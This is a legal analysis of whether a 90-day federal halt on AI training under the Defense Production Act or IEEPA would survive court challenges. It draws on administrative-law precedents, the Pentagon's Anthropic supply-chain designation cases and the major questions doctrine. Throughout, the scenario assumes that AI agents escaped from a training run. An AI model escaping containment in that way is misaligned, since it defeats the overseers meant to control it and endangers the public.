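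Commerce would also have to address alternatives, which the safety agency in State Farm failed to do. It could have paused only the company responsible, required every laboratory to disconnect its training computers from the internet, or demanded reports and inspections. A company could also cite the events of June, when Commerce withdrew its controls on Anthropic after 18 days in return for commitments on security and cooperation. Commerce would need to explain why it could not get such commitments from the whole industry now. It might answer that negotiating with every developer would take too long, or that this incident had happened despite such commitments.

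Michigan v. EPA requires an agency to consider cost when the statutory standard is "appropriate", so Commerce should at least estimate the losses from idle data centers and consider whether foreign developers would catch up. A court would probably not expect a precise figure from officials who had only a few days to decide.

Commerce would need to justify the computing threshold and the length of the halt separately. It could borrow the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's reporting order, but a threshold suitable for requiring reports may not justify stopping work. If the model that escaped had used less computing than that, the halt would exempt the kind of training that caused the emergency. To justify the length, Commerce could list the work it expected to finish during the halt, such as 30 days to find out how the agents escaped and 60 to test containment at other laboratories.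 Judges usually allow an agency some latitude in choosing a number, but they are less lenient when it gives no reason for its choice.

The administration's earlier statements would be a further difficulty, because Trump disclaimed mandatory licensing in June and rejected new guardrails in September. The Supreme Court allows an agency to change its policy if the agency acknowledges the change and gives good reasons for it (*FCC v. Fox*, 2009), and a serious disaster would be a good reason.

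### A false reason

A well-documented order can still fail if the stated reason is not the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had added a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Roberts, writing for the Court, found that the evidence could support asking the question, but the documents showed that Ross had wanted it since early in his time in office and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court found the explanation contrived, by five votes to four, and sent the matter back.

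Judges usually review only the record an agency gives them, and a company needs a strong showing of bad faith to obtain evidence from outside it. Mixed motives are normal in government and do not make an order unlawful. A nationwide halt would be fairly safe from a claim of pretext, since it would hurt the administration's friends in the industry along with its critics. A pause at one company would be more vulnerable, especially if messages showed that officials had planned to punish the company before the incident and then used the incident as an excuse.

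This rule comes from the APA, so it would not apply directly to an order signed by the President. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, for example that the government was retaliating against the company for its speech.

### Ninety days in court

A full lawsuit would outlast the halt, so the company would immediately ask for a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which blocks the government while the case goes on. It would have to show that it was likely to win, that it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favored it. Courts often do not count lost money as irreparable harm, but some do when the company cannot recover it, and a company generally cannot recover such losses from the federal government. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the DPA protects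 companies from damages for complying with an order that later proves invalid, so the company could not easily claim that its customers would sue it for missed deadlines. The judge would have to weigh any harm the company did show against the chance of another model escaping.

Courts can move quickly when they have to. In September 2020, Judge Nichols blocked the removal of TikTok from American app stores hours before it was due to take effect. An urgent request favors arguments about the limits of the power, because a judge can quickly consider what "allocate" means, while a challenge to Commerce's reasons may require thousands of pages that the government has not yet produced. Judges would probably first address those limits, which the discretion exception leaves them to decide.

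Whether the trial judge's ruling is stayed, or paused, during an appeal could matter even more than the ruling itself. The trade court ruled against Trump's tariffs in May 2025, but the government obtained a stay, and the Supreme Court did not decide the case until February 20, 2026. A similar stay would keep a training halt in force for all 90 days, even if the government eventually lost. If the appeals court refused a stay, the companies would resume training, and the original order would have expired by the time the government won an appeal six months later. The administration faced similar time pressure in the census case. The Court had left Commerce free to offer a better reason for the citizenship question, but the forms had to go to the printer, and the administration gave up the question.

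An early ruling might also help only the company that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that an injunction should generally go no further than the plaintiffs need. The APA also allows a judge to postpone an agency's action, which could lift the halt for every developer at once, but a judge could not use that power against an order exempt from APA review. The other laboratories would then have to bring their own cases, and they would do so within days because competitors would already be training again.

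If the halt expired before the court ruled, the government would ask the court to dismiss the case as moot. Courts make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to litigate and are likely to recur between the same parties, and a renewable 90-day order could qualify.

A company that ignored the order and waited for a ruling would take a large risk. The DPA lets the government seek an injunction without posting a bond. A willful violation of an allocation order carries up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000, though the fine is trivial beside the cost of a training run. After the order or the DPA's own authority ended, the government could still prosecute the company for training it did while the order was in force.

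## How far judges defer to emergency and security decisions

The government would defend an AI halt in court partly by arguing that the President knows more about the emergency than any judge, so the court should read his powers generously. This argument mixes different kinds of deference. A judge may defer to the government on the facts, such as how likely another escape is, or on its choice of response. Deferring on what a statute means goes further, and a halt based on the word "allocate" would probably need that kind of deference most.

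### The entry ban

The government would probably cite *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) first. In September 2017 President Trump restricted entry by nationals of eight countries, six of them with Muslim majorities, after officials had reviewed how well foreign governments shared information about travelers. He relied on an immigration law that lets the President suspend the entry of any class of foreigners "for such period as he shall deem necessary", or impose any restrictions he thinks appropriate, whenever he "finds" that their entry would be "detrimental to the interests of the United States". The Supreme Court ruled for the government by five votes to four.

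Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the provision "exudes deference to the President in every clause". It required only that the President make a finding, which he had done. Roberts thought a "searching inquiry" into whether the reasons were persuasive would not fit such broad language. The Court thus deferred to the President on the danger and on the choice of countries, conditions and duration.

But Roberts interpreted the statute himself. The challengers argued that to "suspend" entry means to stop it temporarily, so a ban with no end date was unlawful. Roberts answered that the word does not require the President to set an end date in advance. He also examined other parts of immigration law and concluded that they did not rule out the ban.

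The decision is a weaker precedent on emergencies than it looks, because the President's wide discretion came from the text of the law and did not depend on an emergency. Congress had limited earlier versions of the provision to war and national emergency, and the challengers argued that it had meant to keep that limit. Roberts rejected that argument because Congress had left those words out of the current version.

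Section 101 of the DPA has a similar judgment clause, which would help the government defend the length and scope of an AI halt. But a power to suspend entry plainly covers an entry ban, whereas challengers would dispute from the start whether "allocate" covers a halt to AI training. Courts have also long deferred to presidents on who may enter the country, but they have no such tradition for what an American company does with its own computers.

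### Two words in the National Guard law

In October 2025 Trump called 300 members of the Illinois National Guard into federal service over the governor's objection, and also sent Guard members from Texas. He wanted them to protect immigration officers and federal buildings around Chicago from protesters. A federal statute lets the President call up as many Guard members "as he considers necessary" when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". A trial judge found the government's account of the protests unreliable and blocked the deployment. An appeals court left the troops under federal control but would not let the government deploy them.

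On December 23, 2025, the Supreme Court refused to lift the block. It based its decision on the meaning of "regular forces", not on how violent the protests were or how far to trust the President's view of them. The government took the phrase to mean civilian officers, so an overwhelmed immigration agency might be enough to meet the statute's condition. The Court concluded that the phrase probably means the regular military. On that reading, the President must be unable to enforce the law with the military, a condition that can apply only where the military may legally enforce it. Federal law usually forbids the military from doing so, and the government had not identified any authority to use it that way in Illinois.

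Three justices dissented. Justice Alito objected that Illinois had not pressed this argument. It came from a friend-of-the-court brief by the law professor Martin Lederman.

The ruling was preliminary, and the Court said only what the words "likely" mean, but it is still an awkward precedent for a government that hopes to win by describing a danger. The Guard statute leaves the number of troops to the President's judgment, but not the meaning of "regular forces". Once the Court had interpreted that term against him, his view of the protests became irrelevant. An AI company would ask the court to treat "allocate" the same way, so that the judge would never need to decide how dangerous the escaped agents were.

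### Coal plants and the word "emergency"

In the litigation over aging power plants, by contrast, the statute is clear about what the government may do, and the dispute is over when it may do it. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act of 1935 applies in wartime or whenever the Energy Department "determines that an emergency exists" because of a shortage of electricity or certain other causes. The department may then order the temporary connections and generation that "in its judgment will best meet the emergency" and serve the public interest. Because the section leaves both the finding of an emergency and the choice of response to the department's judgment, it would satisfy even Judge Thapar's standard for delegated discretion.

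In late May 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy ordered CMS Energy not to retire its J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan as planned. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) reports that the department has since kept other plants open in the same way, including units in Washington State, Indiana and Colorado, and that opponents have petitioned the D.C. Circuit for review. In its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026), the department stood by its finding of an emergency in parts of the Midwest, which it attributed to shortages of electricity and generating plants and to "other causes".

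Michigan and environmental groups say that no emergency exists. The state's attorney general argues that the department had previously delayed a plant's retirement only when the utility or a local government body asked, and only to meet a concrete emergency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration leans on coal power plants to address rising energy demand*. Inside Climate News reported that the government answered at a hearing on May 15, 2026 that it alone has the power to decide whether an energy emergency exists.

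That answer combines a factual claim with a legal one. How much electricity the Midwest will need next summer is a technical forecast, which judges are used to leaving to agencies. But whether a shortage several years away can be an "emergency" depends on what the word means, and after Loper Bright a court would normally decide that independently. The three judges seem to have seen the difficulty, since S&P Global reported that they pressed both sides on how to define an energy emergency. They did not rule immediately.

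The timing may worry an AI company more than the legal theory. The department has issued its orders for about 90 days at a time and then renewed them. The May hearing was the first on any of the orders, and the order at issue was already a year old. Four days later, the department issued its fifth order for the Campbell plant, which ran until August 16, according to a challenge by the Michigan Attorney General. By the end of that order, the series had kept the plant open for almost 15 months. The government could renew a 90-day AI halt in the same way before a court decided the first lawsuit.

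### Anthropic and the 2010 supply-chain law

The best comparison is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because two courts reviewed much the same decision under similar statutes. On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced the same day that the company was a supply-chain risk. He signed a formal determination on March 3, relying on a law from 2010 and another from 2018. Anthropic had to challenge his use of each law in a different court.

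The 2010 law lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems to reduce the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. He must first determine in writing that doing so is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set the designation aside on August 27 in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

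Lin read the definition as covering hidden sabotage and hacking, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She reasoned that the limits on the Secretary's power would mean nothing if hard bargaining could make a company an adversary. The government argued that predicting supply-chain risk requires military expertise, so courts should defer as much as possible. Lin replied that "even according maximum deference" she found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its model.

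The government's evidence was thin. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, although Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary. In a March 17 declaration, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off its model, Claude, during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk of a corrupted update. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

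The record also contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, though the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude. Lin also doubted that the stated reason was the real one. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Relying partly on the census case, Lin held that the designation was arbitrary as well as outside the statute. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a hearing before the designation.

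Hegseth had gone further in his February post and forbidden military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute gave him that power. But Dalton, the naval shipyard case, helped defeat one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his own authority.

### The same decision under the 2018 law

Congress worded the 2018 law more broadly. It covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to "deny" or disrupt its use. It also requires the Secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

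Judge Katsas, who had written the decision on the Xinjiang spinning mill, wrote for himself and Judge Rao. At the May argument, both had questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In the opinion they called for "more deference" on questions that involve assessments of national security, but they did not extend that deference to the statute's definition. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, describes how the majority studied the statute's verbs in detail. The majority read "manipulate" as skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. Neither word requires a bad motive, so Anthropic's good intentions did not matter.

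The majority found the definition met because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks. It accepted the Pentagon's view of nearly everything else. Anthropic said it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. The court answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't rely on systems "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" rather than use less intrusive measures, so that he would not have to study every use of Claude by every contractor. It also held that any failure to give notice beforehand was harmless, because Anthropic had since argued its case to the Pentagon and lost.

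An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and the judges viewed this differently. Katsas thought it helped explain why the Pentagon was unsure that Claude would perform when needed. In Lin's view, the question led to nothing, and Anthropic had told the Pentagon before the designation that it did not object to that use.

Judge Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words beside it, "sabotage" and "maliciously", and that Congress was concerned with subversive acts carried out by deception, which do not include a contractor openly enforcing its contract. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

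Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 definition. The two rulings are legally compatible because the 2010 statute requires an adversary and the other does not. The two judges disagree about how much to trust the Pentagon. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a fair reason not to buy Claude, but it does little to show that Anthropic might secretly corrupt it, as the 2010 law required.

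### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those with no hostile motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Kevin Frazier, who co-wrote the skeptical article on the DPA with Dean Ball, objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats. Rozenshtein and Ball had both joined briefs supporting Anthropic.

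The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* as ongoing in mid-November. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Until the full court acts, the September ruling remains a precedent in the D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal agencies.

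### Threats and powers

In the two Supreme Court cases and the two Anthropic rulings, judges divided the work with the executive as follows:

| Dispute | Facts about the threat | Choice of measure | Meaning of the statute | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry ban | Deferred | Deferred | Court decided | Government |
| Illinois National Guard | Not settled | Not settled | Court decided | Illinois |
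| Anthropic in California | No basis found, even with deference | Rejected | Court decided | Anthropic |
| Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit | Deferred | Deferred | Court decided | Government |

Judges generally leave threat assessments to the executive. If Commerce said that another group of agents could escape from a training run within weeks, few judges would substitute their own estimate. That deference has limits, and Lin withheld it in her ruling when the government kept changing its account and had not followed the procedures Congress required.

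Companies can just as fairly conclude that judges decide for themselves what power a statute grants. None of these courts adopted the government's reading simply because it was the government's. In the tariff case, too, six justices ruled on the meaning of "regulate" without asking whether the declared emergencies were real.

Judges who interpret a statute independently can still read it broadly. Katsas used a dictionary to define "manipulate" without deferring to the Pentagon, but his definition was so broad that deference on the facts decided the rest. A judge with the same approach might find that a dictionary definition of "allocate" includes assigning computers to no use. Henderson's method, which reads a verb in light of the words around it and Congress's concerns, would help a company challenging a halt more.

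The D.C. Circuit's ruling is also a limited precedent for an AI halt because it concerned what the Pentagon bought and what its contractors could use in its own systems. Judge Lin, who ruled against the Pentagon, agreed that it was free to choose its suppliers. An order to stop training would govern what companies do on their own premises with their own money, so a judge could defer to the Pentagon's purchasing decisions without deferring to such an order from Commerce.

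Judges may defer most when deciding whether to suspend a government action early in a case, before they reach any of these questions. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", Anthropic, against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. Henderson sat on that panel too. In California, by contrast, an early injunction had blocked the other designation for over five months by the time Lin gave her final ruling. A nationwide halt would cost far more than one company's contracts, so a court would find it harder to call the harm contained.

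### Stricter limits on emergencies

Ilya Somin, a law professor who helped to bring the tariff case, thinks that courts and Congress give presidents too much freedom to use emergency powers. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) complains that presidents have tried to turn powers meant for extraordinary, unexpected crises into blank checks. In a 2025 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, he argued that courts should give "emergency" its ordinary meaning of a sudden, unexpected crisis, and that Congress should limit the emergencies that presidents declare to 30 days. He quoted the description of emergencies as "rare and brief" in the House report that led to IEEPA.

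Another article, in Lawfare, calls for courts to review more closely a president's bad-faith use of emergency powers. Congress can also tighten the rules. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) points out that the Constitution gives presidents no express emergency powers, though modern presidents have increasingly claimed to have some.

Because IEEPA requires a declared emergency, Somin's limit would remove the legal basis for a halt under that statute after 30 days unless Congress acted. The limit would not affect a halt under section 101 of the DPA unless Congress also passed the pending House bill. His definition of an emergency would matter most for a halt that came before any disaster. An attack by escaped agents would be sudden, but the general danger of advanced AI is not unexpected, since company heads and senators have been warning about it in public.

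The best reply to Somin is that some dangers build slowly and in plain view, and by the time they become sudden it may be too late to prevent them. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Debate Energy Emergency Keeping Coal Plants Open* (2026) reports that a judge at the Campbell plant hearing raised the case of a serious shortage that is still some way off but that the government must act now to avert. A rule that only surprises count as emergencies would penalize a government for listening to warnings. It would also leave judges to decide, within days, how urgent a technical danger is.

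Somin's side can answer that Congress has time to legislate about a danger everyone sees coming. This answer has some force for AI, because Congress already has a bill that would grant the power to halt training. But a bill can sit in committee while a danger grows. That objection is weaker against the 30-day limit than against the definition, because the limit would let the President act on his own judgment at first and then leave the decision to Congress, and no court would have to decide what an emergency is.

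Congress has delegated emergency authority in roughly 150 provisions, many of them broad. Writing on the Notice & Comment blog, Elena Chachko proposes a narrower rule, "authority-matching", for reading them. A court would presume that a broad emergency statute does not confer a new power if a more specific statute ordinarily governs the same kind of action. This would stop presidents from declaring an emergency to escape the conditions in ordinary laws. It would do little to stop an AI halt today, since no federal statute ordinarily governs the training of AI models. If Congress passed a licensing law with its own conditions for a pause, the presumption would weigh against a President who used IEEPA to avoid them.

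## Whether the major questions doctrine decides the case first

The major questions doctrine, which requires clear congressional authorization, may matter more to an AI halt than the end of Chevron deference. A nationwide halt could fail that test even if the statute leaves a great deal to the President's judgment. The best evidence for this view is that the Supreme Court blocked three federal agency measures responding to COVID-19 between 2021 and 2023, while Chevron was still law. All three measures rested on broadly worded laws, and at least two of those laws expressly left the decision to an official's judgment.

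### The eviction ban

In March 2020 Congress imposed a 120-day ban on evictions from rental properties with federal support, and let it expire in July. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then banned evictions from all residential property in the country, with criminal penalties, and extended the ban several times. The agency reasoned that some evicted tenants would move to another state and take the virus with them.

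The CDC relied on a 1944 law that lets the Surgeon General make regulations that "in his judgment are necessary" to stop disease from spreading between states. The law's next sentence lists inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals or articles, and ends with "other measures, as in his judgment may be necessary". Both sentences leave the choice of measure to the Surgeon General's judgment, so even Judge Thapar would probably find that this law delegates discretion.

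The government lost anyway, by six votes to three, in the Supreme Court's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021). The unsigned opinion began with the statute's text, taking its list of measures as a guide to the kind Congress meant. Fumigation and the other listed measures attack a disease directly, while an eviction spreads it to another state only if the tenant moves there while infected. The majority added that "even if the text were ambiguous", the scope of the power would count against the government. The ban covered at least 80 percent of the country, including between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. The majority used the nearly $50 billion that Congress had provided in rental aid as a rough measure of the economic impact.

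No earlier regulation under the 1944 law had come close to that size. The government identified no limit on the power except that the CDC must consider a measure necessary. The justices asked whether the CDC could then order free grocery deliveries for the sick, or free high-speed Internet for people working from home.

Commerce would face the same kind of question if it argued that "allocate" in section 101 of the DPA covers a training ban. A judge might ask whether the President could also stop the production of cars or close social networks for 90 days. If the government could answer only that he would have to consider the measure necessary for the national defense, it would be in the same position as the CDC.

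Justice Breyer, dissenting, read the list of measures as adding to the CDC's power. He pointed out that the law allows quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than an eviction ban restricts landlords. He also noted that Congress had extended the CDC's ban for a month and named the section of the law the CDC relied on. The majority still found no authority for the ban. That makes it harder for the government to argue that Congress accepted a broad reading of the DPA by renewing it, since the renewals did not mention AI.

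### Two vaccine rules

In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the Court blocked an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule that required vaccination or testing for 84 million workers. OSHA's statute aims at "safe and healthful working conditions" and lets the agency issue temporary emergency standards. The majority reasoned that OSHA may set workplace safety standards, not broad public health measures, and that the agency had never adopted a public health rule of this kind in half a century. Three justices dissented, stressing the breadth of the statute and the scale of the crisis.

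In the same month, the Court upheld a vaccine rule for millions of health-care workers in *Biden v. Missouri*. The statute gave the Department of Health and Human Services only a general power to set safety requirements for health-care facilities and did not mention vaccines. But states commonly required vaccinations for these workers, and the federal government regularly required them to take other precautions. In 2026, Justice Kavanaugh called the vaccine rule "undoubtedly major". So the Court can uphold a very large emergency measure under a generally worded statute if the measure resembles what the agency already does.

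Commerce could say that it runs the DPA's priorities and allocations system and already tests AI models. But it has never stopped companies from developing a product because the product was dangerous.

### "As the Secretary deems necessary"

The HEROES Act of 2003, the statute in the student-loan case, comes closest to the wording of section 101. It lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" student-aid rules "as the Secretary deems necessary" in connection with a war, another military operation or a national emergency. The Biden administration relied on the act for a plan to cancel up to $10,000 of debt for most eligible borrowers and up to $20,000 for some who had received federal grants (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The plan would have canceled about $430 billion and affected nearly all borrowers, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023).

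Six justices ruled against the plan. According to Midpage's summary of *Biden v. Nebraska*, they held that the words "waive" and "modify", alone or together, did not allow the Secretary to replace the existing terms with a new forgiveness program, and they used the major questions doctrine to reinforce that conclusion. The majority rejected the government's argument that the "whole point" of an emergency law was to give officials discretion to deal with the unforeseen.

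The act let the Secretary decide how much waiver or modification an emergency required, but not what "waive" and "modify" mean. Section 101 has the same structure, with "allocate" as the verb.

The test comes from *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the power-plant case in which the Court first named the doctrine. The EPA had to identify the "best system of emission reduction", and "best" sounds at least as flexible as "appropriate". The Court accepted that the dictionary definitions of such words might cover a nationwide shift away from coal. It still required clear congressional authorization, because the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress and because Congress seldom delegates a decision of that size in vague language.

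### How much the losses prove about Chevron

The eviction and student-loan cases show that a clause letting an agency use its judgment does not protect a very large measure from being blocked, and that a court could block one even while Chevron was in force. The eviction opinion does not mention Chevron. But the Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under Chevron since 2016, and the justices may have stopped deferring altogether, so their refusal to defer in 2021 is weak evidence that the major questions doctrine was the stronger of the two rules.

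Lower courts had not halted the CDC's eviction ban. A trial judge ruled against the CDC in May 2021 but suspended the ruling during the appeal. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., kept the suspension in place and found the government's arguments stronger than the trial judge had. The ban lasted for most of a year, apart from a gap of a few days.

In June 2021 Kavanaugh agreed that the CDC had exceeded its authority, but he voted to leave the eviction ban in place because it had only a few weeks to run. Four other justices would have ended it immediately, so his vote kept it in force. The ban expired on July 31, the CDC imposed a nearly identical one three days later, and the Court blocked that one on August 26. A 90-day halt to AI training might therefore run its full term even if most justices considered it unlawful, but a renewal might last only weeks.

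### The tariffs

The tariff decision of February 2026, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, brought the doctrine to IEEPA. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the power to "regulate" importation does not include tariffs. He accepted that the word covers much of what a government does from day to day, but found that it does not usually include taxing, and the government could not name any other statute in which it does. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate the trading of securities but may not tax it. Roberts added that if "regulate" were as broad as the dissent thought, the eight other verbs in the provision would be "wasted ink". Reading "regulate" to include taxing would also make IEEPA partly unconstitutional, because the same provision covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax.

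A company fighting an AI halt could make two of these arguments about the DPA. If "allocate" let the President dictate anything a data center does, Congress would hardly have needed a separate power to put defense contracts first. And when Congress has wanted to let a President stop an activity, it has used plainer verbs, such as "prohibit" in IEEPA and "suspend" in the Communications Act.

Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine. There, Roberts noted that no earlier President had used IEEPA for tariffs, and that the government itself estimated the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and support trade agreements worth $15 trillion. He refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine, citing the student-loan case and Justice Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Dozens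 of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, declared over the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. A government lawyer defending an AI halt cannot expect those three justices to relax the doctrine because the danger is urgent.

Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the same result without the doctrine. IEEPA combines nine verbs with eleven kinds of dealing in foreign property, which makes 99 possible actions by her count, and a tariff would be the only one that raises revenue. She noted that when Congress delegates power over tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and limits the rate, the duration or the procedure. Jackson wrote separately that the committee reports on IEEPA settle the matter, because they describe a power to control or freeze foreign property.

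*The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) sorts the justices into three camps. All six in the majority agreed on how to read the word "regulate" in context (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so they did not need the doctrine to reach their result. But according to The Volokh Conspiracy, four separate opinions embrace the doctrine in different ways, so it looks likely to remain law even though its content looks unsettled.

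Gorsuch treats the major questions doctrine as a clear-statement rule that protects Congress's power, and would reject a claim to extraordinary power that rests only on broad wording. He does not require particular words. "Tax on imported goods" would have been enough for tariffs, so a power to "stop production" would probably be enough for an AI halt. Barrett treats the doctrine as part of the ordinary reading of a statute in context. In her view, a sensible reader expects Congress to make the biggest decisions itself, but clues less obvious than a clear statement can show that it delegated one. She is more likely than Gorsuch to be persuaded by evidence that officials in the Korean War understood "allocate" to include bans.

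The decision does not rule out a halt under IEEPA. One of the 98 other actions Kagan counted is to "prohibit" the "use" of property, and Roberts gave prohibiting transactions as an example of what IEEPA allows. The main obstacles would still be IEEPA's requirements of a foreign interest in the property and a foreign threat.

### Kavanaugh's four factors

Justice Kavanaugh dissented in the tariff case, with Justices Thomas and Alito. He strongly supports the doctrine but thought IEEPA clearly authorized tariffs. He drew four factors from earlier cases for deciding whether general wording is clear enough, and Justice Gorsuch accepted much the same list but did not consider it complete. For a halt under section 101, some of these factors suggest the wording is clear enough, while others suggest it is not.

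| Factor | What helps the government | What helps the company |
|---|---|---|
| A new power found in an old law | Officials rationed metals under the same words in the 1950s | No President has used the DPA to stop development of a dangerous product |
| Past readings by the executive | Commerce's rules let an allocation order stop production | The same rules tie allocation to shortages |
| A match with the agency's expertise | Commerce administers the system and tests AI models | It has little experience of shutting down research |
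| Whether the wording is obscure | Section 101 is the heart of the DPA | "Allocate" is an odd verb for keeping computers idle |

The first factor may count for most, because Kavanaugh considers it the doctrine's "most prominent work". He adds that courts grow more skeptical when Congress has repeatedly declined to grant the power in question by law. A single bill that has sat in committee since September is hardly a repeated refusal. If Congress votes down the version that Senator Sanders plans to introduce in January, companies will have a better argument against a halt.

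On the last factor, Gorsuch replied that a provision can be central to a statute and still be too general. In his view, "regulate" was not enough because it could cover almost anything. "Allocate" is less vague, but its narrower meaning makes it harder to read as authorizing a halt.

### National security and foreign affairs

Kavanaugh also argued in the tariff case that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs or national security, which could take an AI halt outside it altogether. One basis for the doctrine is that Congress should not give away its lawmaking power, but courts have long allowed broader delegations in foreign affairs. The other is that Congress does not usually delegate huge decisions in vague terms, but in this field it often does so on purpose because threats from abroad are hard to foresee. Kavanaugh also set out this view in a concurrence in Consumers' Research,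 the telecommunications case, but the majority there did not adopt it.

Kavanaugh relies on two precedents that he thinks would almost certainly have been decided differently under the major questions doctrine. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorized "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible, and in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) the Court found that this covered detaining an American citizen who had fought with the Taliban, although the law did not mention detention. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) the Court upheld President Reagan's suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran, although it admitted that no statute specifically authorized it.

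He also points out that only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied the doctrine in the tariff case. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson do not accept it at all, and the three dissenters would not use it in foreign affairs. Since six justices would not apply it in foreign affairs, he considers it at least an open question whether the doctrine applies there. Lawfare agrees that the limited support for this part of Roberts's opinion affects what the decision means for later cases.

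Roberts answered that tariffs belong to Congress alone in peacetime, whatever their effect on other countries, and left open whether the same is true of other powers. Gorsuch would relax the doctrine only where the President has a constitutional power of his own, such as command of the armed forces. He explained *Hamdi* that way, since detaining enemy fighters is a normal part of waging war. He also asked whether Kavanaugh's view would make climate change and the pandemic foreign affairs because both crossed borders.

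An order to stop training in American data centers after an American company's careless testing fits Kavanaugh's exception poorly, since he stressed that tariffs do not apply to goods made in the United States. He accepted that security measures often have large domestic effects, but a statute about "national defense" should not be exempt from the doctrine just because of that label, since Congress has defined the term so broadly. Gorsuch's version would help the government even less, because a President has no evident constitutional power to stop private companies from training models. In 1952 the Court refused to let President Truman seize steel mills, even though the government believed the seizure was necessary to avert a national catastrophe.

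Thomas might also be hard to persuade. He joined Kavanaugh's dissent, but wrote separately that Congress may not delegate the power to make rules that deprive people of life, liberty or property. He did not object to the tariffs because he regards importing goods as a privilege, but using one's own computers within the country looks more like a property right.

The exception to the major questions doctrine would be much more plausible if a foreign intelligence service had taken control of the escaped agents, because the halt would then respond to a foreign attack. Even if the doctrine did not apply, a company could still argue that the statute, read in the ordinary way, does not cover the order.

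### Warnings about mobilization

Most writing on the doctrine and the DPA concerns orders to produce more, not less. *Is Mobilization a Major Question?* (Ward 2025) describes a hypothetical crisis over Taiwan in early 2027. The President orders the largest defense contractors to prioritize new weapons over older ones and over sales to foreign governments. The contractors, which earn about 40 percent of their revenue abroad, sue under the major questions doctrine, and mobilization stalls while the courts decide.

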